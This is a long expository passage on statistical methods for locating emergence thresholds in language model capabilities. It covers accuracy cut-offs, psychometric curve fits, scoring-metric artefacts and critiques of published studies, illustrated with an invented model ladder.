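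*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) proves a version of this formula for a model's confidence in a statement. Its version gives an upper bound on the floor. If the shortfall from full confidence is at most a·N^(−α), the model clears τ at every size beyond the one in the formula, but it may clear it earlier. The paper also assumes that confidence approaches 100% as models grow. On real tests, accuracy often levels off below 100%, for instance because some answers in the key are wrong. The S-curve for the invented ladder levels off at 88%, so a 90% cut-off gives no floor.

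### The 80% rule in AgentFloor

In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) applied cut-offs to tool use, tasks that require a model to call functions such as a record search. They tested 16 open models, from 0.27B to 32B parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on six tiers of difficulty with five tasks each. Each open model made 125 attempts per tier.

In their map of results, they marked a floor as cleared when the score itself was at least 80%, but for their recommendations to users, they required the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 80%.

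| Tier | What the tier adds | Smallest open model scoring at least 80% | Smallest with its interval above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Following instructions, no tools | 0.6B | 4B |
| A | One tool call | 3B | 3B |
| B | Two calls in sequence | 2B | none |
| C | A choice that depends on an earlier result | none | none |
| D | Combining sources and recovering from conflicts | none | none |
| E | Long plans under lasting constraints | none | none |

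On the easiest tier, the two rules differ by a factor of nearly seven. On tier B, two models scored 84% with intervals from 78 to 90%, so a slightly longer test might have produced a floor. (A caption on one of the charts gives 32B for this tier, but the 32B model scored only 72%.)

Karmakar and Chatterjee describe the drop between tiers B and C as a qualitative break, because no open model reaches any accuracy target from 60 to 90% on tier C. But an 8B model scored 56% on tier C and a 26B model scored 59%, so a 50% cut-off would put the tier's floor at 8B. Tier C is clearly harder, but whether the difference counts as a break depends on the lowest cut-off considered.

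A bigger problem is that accuracy doesn't rise steadily with size. The floor on tier A0 is 0.6B, where the model scores exactly 80%, but eight of the 14 larger open models score below 80%, including the largest. The first model to reach 80% is therefore a poor guide to which others will. A stricter rule could require every larger model to pass as well, but then tier A0 would have no floor. Some of the disorder comes from mixing families. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, accuracy on tier A rises at every step, from 44% at 0.6B to 96% at 32B, and first passes 80% at 14B, whereas the tier A floor across all families is 3B.

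Each tier also has only five tasks, so a single task can decide whether a model clears the bar. GPT-5 scored 80% on tier A0 because it failed one task in all nine attempts and passed the other four every time. The 95% intervals don't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because Karmakar and Chatterjee resampled the prompts and repeated runs but kept the same five tasks.

The instructions also had a large effect. On one planning task in tier E, Mistral's 8B Ministral model failed all five attempts. Karmakar and Chatterjee then added a sentence to the prompt telling models that they must call the function that submits the decision, and Ministral passed all five. The records of the failed runs show that the model had already made the right sequence of calls but had written its answer as ordinary text, so its original score measured whether it knew how to submit an answer. The added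 sentence did not help four other models, including GPT-5, that all failed before reaching the submission step.

Turning off the reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, moves the Qwen3 family's 80% floor on tier B from 14B to 32B, with no change to the models or the tasks. It lowered accuracy by 9 points for the 8B model and 12 points for the 14B model, but raised it by 12 points for the 32B model. Adding these changes to the original scores puts the 14B model at 72% and the 32B model at 84%.

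### A fraction of the best score

A relative cut-off adapts to the difficulty of the test. The best score in the invented data is 86%, so half of it is 43% and 80% of it is 68.8%. The corresponding floors are 16B and 32B, the same as for the fixed cut-offs, although the 8B model misses the 43% cut-off by one percentage point.

The agreement depends on how far the ladder extends. If it ended at 16B, the best score would be 65%, half of that would be 32.5%, and the floor would fall to 8B. If it ended at 4B, the best score would be 30%, and even the 0.5B model would score more than half of that, so the rule would put the floor at 0.5B for an ability that none of the models had clearly shown. Measuring the fraction from chance instead of from zero helps, but even when every model is guessing there is a best score, and some model will always reach half the distance from chance to that score.

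Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and relative cut-offs in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* Their horizontal axis was the amount of training text, so they located emergence within a training run instead of across model sizes. They tested saved versions of models from four families, mostly between 410M and 13B parameters, on 91 simple tasks such as copying a string, naming a capital, or translating a word and then reversing its letters. For each model, they ranked the tasks by when each emerged. They then measured how well each pair of models' rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

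| Task emerges when accuracy first | Mean agreement over 36 pairs | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 50% | 0.860 | 0.597 |
| Passes 80% and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.790 | 0.599 |
| Reaches 50% of the model's best score | 0.528 | 0.085 |
| Reaches 80% of the model's best score | 0.500 | 0.077 |

Liu and colleagues suggest, convincingly, that a weak model can reach a relative cut-off early without being able to do the task. If the cut-off is half the model's best score, a model that peaks at 4% counts as having acquired the ability at 2%, perhaps through one lucky answer. They add that a stronger model may never meet the same criterion, but this can't be right when the cut-off is a fraction of the model's own best score, since every model reaches its own best score at some point.

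Part of the gap may also come from how they treated failures. Under a fixed cut-off, Liu and colleagues tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place, so hard tasks that two models both fail share last place in both rankings. Under a relative cut-off, almost every task gets a date, including tasks on which accuracy only fluctuated near zero, and the order of those tasks is mostly noise. Comparing only the tasks that both models eventually learned would show how much of the difference remains.

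The fixed cut-offs have a flaw too, because a model can sometimes pass them by guessing. Liu and colleagues describe them as above chance for all tasks, but some of the logic tasks have only 12 questions, all true-or-false. A model that guesses on one of these tasks has a 39% chance of getting more than half right, and it gets another chance at each checkpoint. Its chance of reaching the 80% cut-off is about 2% per checkpoint, and requiring it to hold that score for three checkpoints in a row makes a fluke much less likely. Fixed cut-offs are still better for comparing models, because they require the same performance from each one.

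### The breakpoint of a hinge

A hinge is a line that stays flat at chance up to some size N0 and then rises at a constant rate on the logarithmic axis:

accuracy = chance + s · max(0, log N − log N0).

The analyst fits N0 and the slope s to all the results and takes N0 as the floor. For the invented ladder, ordinary least squares gives N0 = 3.1B and a slope of 15.2 points per doubling. The estimate can fall between tested sizes, and one question more or less hardly changes it. N0 marks the start of the rise, so a model of exactly that size is at chance on the fitted line.

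Large models can distort the estimated floor. A hinge has no upper limit, and the fitted one passes 100% at about 95B, while the real scores have already begun to level off. Adding two invented models, with 128B and 256B parameters and scores of 87%, reduces the slope to 10.3 points per doubling and lowers N0 to 1.7B. This nearly halves the estimated floor, even though the added models provide no new information about small models. Leaving out the 64B model instead raises N0 to 3.6B. Putting an upper limit on the line would reduce this problem, but it would add another parameter to estimate from few points.

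A hinge fit also returns a breakpoint whether or not the data contain one, so 3.1B parameters is a reasonable summary of where the rise begins, but not evidence that the change is sudden.

### Answers that cannot be parsed

All of these rules treat a wrong answer as evidence of a lack of ability. However, automatic scoring usually requires a particular format, and a response is marked wrong if the scoring program can't find an answer in it. If a share r of a model's answers is readable and a share q of those is correct, the score is r·q. A model that guesses among four options and gives a readable answer 80% of the time scores 20%, below the 25% expected by chance. A model that always picks the correct option but has the same formatting problem can't score above 80%.

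Suppose 40 of the invented 4B model's 200 answers were unreadable. Excluding them would leave 60 right out of 160, or 37.5%, which is far above chance, and the significance floor would move from 8B to 4B. Excluding unreadable answers isn't always fair either, because a model may fail to follow the answer format mainly on the hardest questions. The safest course is to publish the share of readable answers next to the scores with and without the unreadable ones.

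Some studies set a separate floor for whether a model's output can be scored. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to forecast quantities such as epidemic cases and house prices by giving five percentiles in a fixed format. They included a model in a dataset's analysis only if it produced a scorable forecast for at least 80% of the series. They then tried to add three smaller models, and most of the attempts failed this requirement. The table compares these models with the weakest model in the main study on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

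| Model | Index | Datasets passed | Readable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 112 | 0 of 2 | 58–66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 113 | 3 of 6 | 40–97% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 114 | 19 of 19 | at least 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 | 0 of 6 | 52–79% |

When models failed, they usually discussed how one might build a forecast instead of producing one. The table doesn't support Merrill and colleagues' interpretation of this as a capability floor at an index of about 115, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is below 115 and passes everything, while Llama-3.1-8B is above it and passes nothing. Qwen2.5-7B produced readable forecasts for 97% of the COVID-19 series but only 40% of the measles series, so its ability to follow the format depends heavily on the task. Training in following instructions may explain these results better than general capability does.

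Format failures can look like a loss of ability in large models too. In AgentFloor, a 24B Mistral model scored 93% on single tool calls but 16% on two calls in sequence. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect a mismatch between the model and the tool-call template, since several much smaller models did well on the same tasks.

Scores below chance can have another cause. *The Kinetics of Training*, a 2026 study that follows models through training, found accuracy systematically below chance on all its multiple-choice tests before the relevant mechanism formed. Because a direct test of the cause was inconclusive, the study presents this only as a correlation that might serve as an early warning. If the same pattern holds across model sizes, a flat line at 25% is the wrong baseline for small models, and a hinge fit should estimate the baseline from the data.

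Using the model's probabilities instead of its written answer avoids the parsing problem. Trott and colleagues did this when they compared the probabilities of two locations. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses a stricter version that needs no accuracy cut-off. Under its definition, an ability has emerged in a model if, at the end of training, the correct next token is the most probable one in the model's entire vocabulary. For example, if a prompt lists the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the most probable next token must be 9. This test gives a yes or no for a single prompt and a single training run, and at small sizes the result can differ between seeds.

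## Measuring the interval from chance to reliable

A floor is a single model size, but accuracy usually rises over a range of sizes. For GPT-3 on three-digit addition, the range was more than tenfold. The transition interval is the range over which accuracy moves from near chance to a stated level of reliability. Each end of the interval needs its own definition and error bars.

Psychologists who study perception have the same problem. In a typical experiment, a faint pattern appears in one of two displays and a person has to say which. At very low contrast the person guesses and scores 50%, and as the contrast increases the score climbs towards 100%. Psychologists call the curve of accuracy against stimulus strength a psychometric function. The same function describes an emergence curve when model size replaces contrast.

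### The psychometric function

Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, use a general form with four parameters. For language models it becomes

accuracy = g + (1 − g − l) · F((log N − m)/w),

where N is the size of the model and F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate g is the height of the plateau on the left, which is 25% if small models guess on four-option questions. The lapse rate l is the error rate that would remain in an arbitrarily large model, so the curve levels off at 1 − l. The midpoint m is the log size at which accuracy is halfway between the two plateaus. The width w determines how gradual the rise is. If w doubles, every part of the rise takes up twice the distance on the logarithmic axis.

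The S-curve in the first section has this form, with g at 25%, l at 12%, a midpoint of about 12.6B and a width of 0.67 doublings. Its F is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Widths from different studies are not always comparable, because some software defines w as the distance from 5% to 95% of the rise, as in the neuroscience study *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* For a logistic curve, that distance is almost six times the w used here.

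Analysts usually fit the curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed results most probable. If model i answers k_i of n_i questions correctly and the curve gives it an accuracy of p_i, the fit maximises

Σ [k_i · ln p_i + (n_i − k_i) · ln(1 − p_i)].

A computer finds the maximum by making repeated small adjustments. For the invented ladder, with g fixed at 25%, the best fit has a ceiling of 88%, a midpoint of 12.3B parameters and a width of 0.63 doublings, close to the curve in the first section. The rise is 10% complete at 4.7B and 90% complete at 32B, so the "threshold" spans a factor of about seven in parameter count.

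### Errors in the guess rate and the ceiling

Maximum likelihood is very sensitive to mistakes where the curve predicts almost none. Wichmann and Hill give the example of an observer who answers the first 49 trials at the highest contrast correctly, then blinks on the fiftieth and guesses wrong. If the analyst fixes the lapse rate at zero, this one answer reduces the slope of the fitted curve from 1.045 to 0.560, because only a shallower curve can make the error likely enough. If the lapse rate is free to vary, the slope is 1.062.

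They then simulated 672,000 experiments with various lapse rates, numbers of trials and placements of the test points. Fixing the lapse rate at zero made the estimated slope up to 30% too low, and adding trials only narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong value. Fixing the rate at a small positive number worked only if the true rate was within about one percentage point of it.

The invented ladder shows how much this can affect an emergence curve. The second row of the table assumes that large models would eventually reach 100% accuracy. The third row sets the guess rate at 20%, as an analyst might if they thought the questions had five options.

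| Assumption | Midpoint | 10% of the rise | 90% of the rise | Ratio | 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 25%, ceiling estimated | 12.3B | 4.7B | 32B | 7 | 29B |
| g = 25%, ceiling fixed at 100% | 17B | 3.7B | 79B | 21 | 35B |
| g = 20%, ceiling estimated | 12B | 3.0B | 47B | 16 | 33B |

If the ceiling is fixed at 100%, the 64B model's 86% has to be part of the climb, so the curve becomes shallower and its midpoint moves right. If the guess rate is set to 20%, the small models' 25% has to be part of the climb too, and the rise seems to start earlier. A standard chi-squared test would reject neither of these mistaken fits (p-values of about 0.15 and 0.24), although comparing the second row directly with the first gives clear evidence against the fixed ceiling (p < 0.01). The size at which accuracy reaches 80% moves much less than the size at which 90% of the rise is complete, which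 is a good reason to define the upper end of the interval by a stated accuracy.

Wichmann and Hill let the lapse rate vary only between 0 and 6%, because they believed trained observers rarely lapse more often. That limit makes little sense for language models, whose ceilings also reflect wrong answer keys, refusals and unreadable answers. *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin* is a closer parallel, because some children in that study could not do well even with the largest difference in pitch. The researchers left the lapse rate unconstrained and used it to measure the best performance a child could reach. They usually fitted no curve when a child's overall results did not differ from chance. Analysts of emergence curves could adopt that rule too.

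An estimated ceiling is trustworthy only if the ladder extends far enough. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts only errors on the upper plateau as lapses, since errors on the easiest items tested may mean the items were not easy enough. Without the invented 64B model, a curve with a ceiling of 100% passes within two percentage points of every remaining result, but it reaches 90% of its rise at about 53B instead of 32B.

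The guess rate also needs checking. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) estimated a guess rate for each question in 11 benchmarks and found large differences. A question about sorting words alphabetically had a very low rate, while a multiple-choice question about scientific studies had an exceptionally high one, perhaps because its text is available online and was in the models' training data. The g of a whole test is an average of these rates, so it need not equal one divided by the number of options. The neuroscience study measured its guess rate directly, using trials with no stimulus. A tester could do something similar by giving a model the answer options without the question, though this would not detect a memorised answer that the model produces only when given the question.

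### The start, the end and their error bars

The natural lower end of the interval is the model size at which ability becomes detectable. Like the significance floor, this size depends on the length of the test, so the definition has to include the number of questions. The lower end can be defined as the size at which a model would score significantly above chance on a test of n questions four times out of five. With 200 four-option questions, this requires a true accuracy of about 33%, which the fitted curve reaches at 5.3B parameters. With 2,000 questions, it requires about 27.5%, which the curve reaches at 3.0B.

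The upper end of the interval depends on how the model will be used. If a user can check each answer, 80% accuracy may be enough. If a task requires ten correct answers in a row and errors are independent, a model needs 97.8% accuracy on each answer to have an 80% chance of finishing. The invented ladder levels off at 88%, and at that accuracy a model would finish only 28% of the time. The ladder therefore doesn't reach the upper end for this task, and any reported value would come from extrapolating beyond the plateau.

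The next table gives both definitions of each end. Its confidence intervals come from a large-sample approximation with g fixed at 25%.

| Point on the invented curve | Accuracy | Size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the rise | 31% | 4.7B | 3.4B–6.5B |
| Detectable with 200 questions | 33% | 5.3B | 3.9B–7.1B |
| Midpoint | 56% | 12.3B | 10B–15B |
| Reliable enough for an 80% use | 80% | 29B | 23B–38B |
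| 90% of the rise | 81.5% | 32B | 21B–51B |

The last two rows describe almost the same accuracy, but the interval is much wider for 90% of the rise because that point depends on the ceiling, which can be estimated only from the largest models. The ratio between the 10% and 90% points has a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 14. Even 3.5 is well above the ratio that a sudden jump between neighbouring sizes would produce. None of these intervals include differences between training runs.

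For small data sets, Wichmann and Hill recommend the bootstrap, described in their companion paper, *The psychometric function II*. The analyst fits the curve and uses it to simulate the whole experiment thousands of times, drawing a new number of correct answers for each test point. Fitting a curve to each simulated data set gives thousands of estimates of each end point. The middle 95% of these estimates form a simple confidence interval, and a further correction allows for bias and skew. The invented ladder has 1,600 answers, more than any data set in their simulations, so the approximation above is probably adequate for the midpoint. It is more doubtful for the upper end, because if a simulated ceiling is only just above 80%, the size needed for 80% accuracy becomes very large, and a symmetrical interval can't represent that.

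The companion paper also shows that testing only near the point of interest works poorly. When the true ceiling was 99% and no test point had an expected accuracy of 95% or more, the confidence intervals were unstable, even for the midpoint. On the invented ladder, only the largest model, at 64B, is comparably far up the curve, so a developer who leaves it out to save money also loses precision about the smaller sizes.

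The result depends most on the arbitrary choice of curve at the lower end, and adding questions reduces this dependence only slowly. Wichmann and Hill compared four S-shaped functions that are practically indistinguishable on a plot. The choice of function made almost no difference to the width of the confidence interval at the midpoint, but where F equals 0.2 it changed the width by nearly a factor of two in one case with 120 trials. People who test for dangerous abilities care most about where a rise begins, so they should fit several functions and report the lowest starting size among those that fit acceptably.

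Widely spaced model sizes leave both ends of the interval uncertain, however many questions each model answers. Suppose the invented ladder had only its 0.5B, 4B and 32B models, scoring 24%, 30% and 82%. Two different curves could pass through the last two results and within about a percentage point of the first. One has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of 17B, and completes 90% of its rise by 57B. The other has a ceiling of 83% and a midpoint of 8.6B, and completes 90% of its rise by 18B. Ten times as many questions would not separate them, but a single model between 4B and 32B probably would. At 16B, for example, the first curve predicts 60% and the second 75%.

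The midpoint and width are two unknowns, so determining them takes at least two models that score clearly between the plateaus. In the full ladder, the invented 8B and 16B models meet this requirement. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 has only one size between the plateaus, 13B, and its 8% accuracy is close to the bottom. When no tested model is in the middle of the rise, a very steep curve and a fairly gradual one can fit equally well, so the upper limit on the interval is the whole gap between the tested sizes on either side of the rise.

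### Sudden questions and gradual averages

A gradual rise in average accuracy can hide steeper rises on groups of questions, as with Li's difficulty tiers, or even on single questions. Suppose each question switches from being guessed to being answered correctly at one exact model size, which differs between questions. Average accuracy then rises in proportion to the share of questions that have switched, and F is the distribution of their switching sizes. On the invented ladder, about 167 of the 200 questions would eventually switch, 134 of them between 4.7B and 32B.

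The same average is also consistent with 200 gradual questions. If each question follows a cumulative normal curve with standard deviation s, and the midpoints are normally distributed with standard deviation d, the average follows a cumulative normal curve with standard deviation

√(s² + d²).

The invented rise corresponds to about 1.1 doublings. Questions with s = 1.1 that all share one midpoint would produce it. So would questions that each complete most of their rise within a 20% increase in model size (s = 0.1), if their midpoints were spread by 1.1 doublings. No amount of data on average accuracy can distinguish these cases.

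*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a separate curve to each question, using the probability that many saved versions of models assign to the correct choice. Each curve has a difficulty, which corresponds to the midpoint, and a discrimination, which is its steepness. The horizontal axis is an estimate of each model's ability, so an analyst still has to relate ability to parameter count before concluding that a question's curve rises suddenly with model size.

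This approach also helps in designing a test. A question provides the most information about models whose ability matches its difficulty, and it provides more about them if its discrimination is high. A test of hard questions therefore measures small models poorly, however many questions it has. To locate where accuracy starts to rise, testers need questions that the smaller models have some chance of answering.

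In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) propose that the flat part of an emergence curve can be an average of opposing trends. They tested 56 models on six tasks and, for each task, chose by hand the compute threshold at which performance takes off. They then grouped the questions by difficulty, judged by how well the models below that threshold did on them, and plotted each group separately against compute.

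As scale increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, forming a U, while performance on easy questions rose, fell, and then improved steadily. These trends could cancel out. In an invented test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, scores go from 30% to 36% and back to 30% on the easy half and from 20% to 14% and back to 20% on the hard half, so the average stays at 25% throughout. The overall score rises sharply only when performance on the easy questions stops falling and begins to improve steadily.

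If this is right, a flat average can hide changes that would help forecast the rise. But sorting the questions by the small models' own scores could create much the same pattern. Suppose all the models below the threshold are guessing, and models of similar size tend to guess alike. The "easy" group then consists of questions that many of them happened to get right. A medium-sized model has similar models on both sides, so its answers agree with the overall average more than the smallest or largest models' answers do. It therefore scores highest on the "easy" group and lowest on the "hard" one. Guessing alone would then produce an inverted U on the "easy" questions and a U on the "hard" ones, which cancel in the average.

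Wu and Lo report that the pattern weakens or disappears when they use another score, and that it is absent on three tasks that show no emergence. The absence fits their explanation, but steady improvement on those tasks could also hide an effect of the sorting. A better test would take difficulty ratings from people or from a separate set of models and look for the same curves. No later study appears to have done this, so the finding is best treated as a promising hypothesis about why some plateaus are flat.

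### Typical models and the best models

Models of the same size can also differ widely. On the false-belief stories of Trott and colleagues, one 13B model scored far above the regression line. The transition interval can therefore depend heavily on whether the curve is drawn through typical models or the best ones.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the second kind. They combined about 5,000 existing models with about 2,400 they tested themselves, on six benchmarks. Their horizontal axis is the compute used to train the base model, excluding post-training. They fitted an S-curve with two free plateaus to the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed.

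Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to the upper edge of the results, rather than through the middle as ordinary fitting would. They used a smoothed version of the pinball loss, which penalises a point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a point the same distance below it (0.98 against 0.02). The total penalty is lowest when about 2% of the models lie above the curve. Unlike a curve through the single best model at each size, this one does not follow every outlier.

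They fitted each curve to the models from one period and tested it on those from the next. Across the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the S-curve differed from the intended 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points. The average error was 2.4 points for a more flexible rising curve and 3.6 for a horizontal line that ignored compute. The S-curve is a sensible choice, but it beat the horizontal line by only 1.4 points, which suggests that this measure is not a demanding test of the curve's shape.

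The gap between typical and best scores depends on the ability. On MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, base models without post-training already scored close to the boundary, but they scored far below it on hard maths problems and on following instructions. Larger base models also scored below smaller ones fairly often, while the boundary for post-trained models rose much more consistently. Any summary of many models would show some of that consistency, but the gap on maths suggests that a curve for base models alone can put the start of a rise far too late.

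A curve for the best models has a higher chance level than a curve for the average model. If many models guess on 200 four-option questions, the luckiest 2% will score above about 31%, so a 0.98-quantile curve starts near 31% instead of 25%. Longer tests reduce this effect. The quantile is also hard to estimate at levels of compute with fewer than 50 models, where the curve depends largely on its assumed shape and on models at other levels.

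The two ends of the interval may need to be read from different curves. For a dangerous ability, the start should be read from the curve for the best models of each size, since one developer with a good training method is enough to produce the ability. For a user who needs 80% accuracy from whichever model is available, the end should be read from the curve for typical or even below-average models. The resulting interval will be wider than the one on either curve alone.

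The interval also needs a date. Zhang and colleagues fitted a second model of the boundary using parameter count and release date. On the hardest level of the maths benchmark MATH, the estimated boundary for 13B models rose from 3% at the start of the data in 2022 to 94% at the end in 2026. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. The best 13B models therefore went through nearly the whole transition on MATH without any change in size.

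## Whether the scoring rule creates the jump

A scoring rule can make steady progress look sudden. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that this accounts for many of the abilities listed by Wei and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues use "emergent" for changes that are both sharp and unpredictable. They claim that the same model outputs can show a jump under one metric and gradual improvement under another.

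### From single tokens to whole answers

Suppose a correct answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match marking gives credit only if all L tokens are right, so

accuracy = p^L.

The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. For a ten-token answer, the two measures look very different.

| Chance of getting each token right | All ten right | Average number wrong |
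|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising p from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors but adds only 8 points to exact-match accuracy, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds about 55 points.

To turn this into an emergence curve, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the cross-entropy loss on each token falls as a power of model size. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so a loss of zero means certainty. If a model of size N has a loss of (c/N)^a, where c and a are positive constants, then

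p = e^(−(c/N)^a) and accuracy = e^(−L(c/N)^a).

On a logarithmic axis, this accuracy stays near zero and then climbs towards 100%, much like the published curves, although the loss falls smoothly throughout.

Under the same formula, a longer answer moves the curve to the right without making it steeper, because multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as multiplying c by L^(1/a). With a = 0.5, the curve for a ten-token answer is the one-token curve shifted to models 100 times larger. Both curves take a 480-fold increase in size to go from 10% to 90%. Exact match can therefore explain why small models score near zero after making real progress. It doesn't explain a steep rise as well, because that requires the loss itself to fall quickly.

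GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition were 1% at 6.7B, 8% at 13B and 80% at 175B. If every answer had three digits and the errors were independent, accuracy on single digits would be the cube root of these scores, or 22%, 43% and 93%. The 6.7B model would then get digits right about twice as often as guessing would. A power law relating loss per digit to model size, fitted to the two smaller models, predicts a score of 79% for the largest, close to the actual 80%. But the 1% is rounded, and a true score between 0.5% and 1.5% would give a prediction between 87% and 71%. It is also easy to find a formula that fits three known results. The fitted exponent is about 0.9, so the loss per digit would almost halve with each doubling of model size. On this account, exact-match scoring hid the early progress, but progress was fast even when measured per digit.

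Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent. In a sum, one missed carry can spoil several digits. When errors cluster like this, whole-answer accuracy is higher than p^L, and it equals p if the tokens in each answer are either all right or all wrong.

### The three tests

The first test used GPT-3 and its instruction-trained version in the four sizes OpenAI then offered, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Exact-match accuracy on four- or five-digit answers seemed to jump. Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer. By that measure, the models improved steadily with size.

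They also generated more questions and found that even the smallest model was above chance on exact match. A short test can easily miss accuracy this low. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time would get a five-digit answer right 0.24% of the time. It would have a 78% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, but less than a 1% chance on 2,000.

This is good evidence that the small models had learned something. It is weaker evidence that the curve has no break, because the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest and a break could lie anywhere between them. Edit distance also gives credit for things that have little to do with addition, such as writing the right number of digits. If the right answer is 1053, the answers 2053 and 1054 get the same score.

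For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed the published BIG-Bench results, using an emergence score from the benchmark's developers. The score is the difference between a model family's best and worst results, divided by the square root of the median squared step between neighbouring sizes. It is negative if the best result comes from a smaller model than the worst. On the invented ladder, the difference is 62 points and the median step is 4.5, so the score is 13.8. Eight models on a straight line would score 7.

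Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench tasks use, at most five showed possible emergence. In a list that Wei compiled by hand, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics, exact string match or multiple-choice grade, which gives credit if the correct option has the highest probability. The 92% should be compared with the share of all scores in the collection that came from those two metrics. If they produced most of the scores, they would account for most of the jumps even if the metric made no difference.

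As a more direct check, Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's score had jumped under multiple-choice marking and marked them again with the Brier score. This is the sum over all options of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The jumps disappeared under this score.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that the Brier score can improve without any gain in ability. On a four-option test with evenly distributed answers, a model that always gives option A 100% probability has a Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives every option 25% has a better score of 0.75, though neither uses the question. Du and colleagues calculated what guessing would score on the four LaMDA tasks, assuming that the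 published scores had been divided by the number of options, and concluded that only the largest model did better. If so, the smaller models' scores improved mostly because the models became less overconfident, and the ability still appeared only at the largest size.

The third test created jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. Autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, made steadily smaller errors as they grew, but their score rose sharply when it was the share of images rebuilt to within a fixed error. Transformers that classify handwritten characters and convolutional networks that read handwritten digits also seemed to jump when they earned credit only for getting a whole set of images right.

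The invented ladder can be marked in the same way. If a model had to answer three independent questions correctly to earn a mark, the 16B, 32B and 64B models would score 27%, 55% and 64%, and the 50% floor would move from 16B to 32B. With groups of five, even the 64B model would score 47%, so the ladder would have no 50% floor. Marking in threes moves the rise to larger models without making it sharper, and the emergence score falls slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2. The image experiments show that a metric can produce an apparent jump, but not how often this happened with language models.

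### Multiple-choice tests and the replies of 2022

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022 and called it incomplete at best, partly because many of their examples are classification tasks. In these tasks a model picks from a few options instead of producing a chain of tokens, so p^L doesn't apply.

The counter-argument is that multiple-choice marking also applies a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which a model has a continuous score Z on each question and passes when Z exceeds a threshold. Accuracy is then the share of questions the model passes. For a multiple-choice question, Z can be the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong option, which makes the threshold zero.

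This threshold hides much less gradual improvement than exact match does. Suppose the leads follow a bell curve across the questions. Accuracy is 25% when the average lead is 0.67 standard deviations below zero. Raising the average from there by a tenth of a standard deviation adds about 3 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 4 at the steepest part of the curve. If the average lead improved steadily, accuracy would therefore start rising above chance immediately.

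If we work backwards from the invented accuracies, we get average leads of −0.71, −0.63, −0.66, −0.52, −0.20, 0.39, 0.92 and 1.08 standard deviations, with the same plateau and rise as before. The average lead can rise towards zero while accuracy stays at 25% only if the spread of the leads shrinks in proportion, as it does when a guessing model becomes less confident in its guesses.

Wei and colleagues measured LaMDA's cross-entropy on six BIG-Bench tasks, three with written answers and three with multiple-choice options. On all six, cross-entropy improved among small models whose ordinary scores were close to random. On the written tasks, its curve also bent at about the model size where the ordinary scores began to rise. On the multiple-choice tasks, cross-entropy fell for both correct and incorrect options, which they attribute to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities. Cross-entropy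 for correct and incorrect options diverged only at a certain model size, after which accuracy rose substantially. Much of the smooth improvement on these three tasks therefore did not reflect a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

They also tried partial-credit metrics on three tasks with written answers, and the jumps remained. The metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which count words or runs of words shared with a reference answer, and BLEURT, a trained model that rates similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE are sharp metrics too. BLEU multiplies the match rates for runs of one to four words, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Even a perfect three-word answer scores zero, because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, both metrics fell steeply when the error rate per token rose slightly. This reply addresses BLEU and ROUGE but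 doesn't explain the BLEURT result.

### Pre-training loss on the horizontal axis

Du and colleagues plotted accuracy against pre-training loss, the average cross-entropy on the training text, instead of model size. Loss combines the effects of size and training in one number, so a small model trained for a long time can have the same loss as a large one trained briefly. Wei and colleagues had drawn a similar plot for Gopher and Chinchilla, but in those families the loss measure followed compute so closely that the plot looked like the one against compute.

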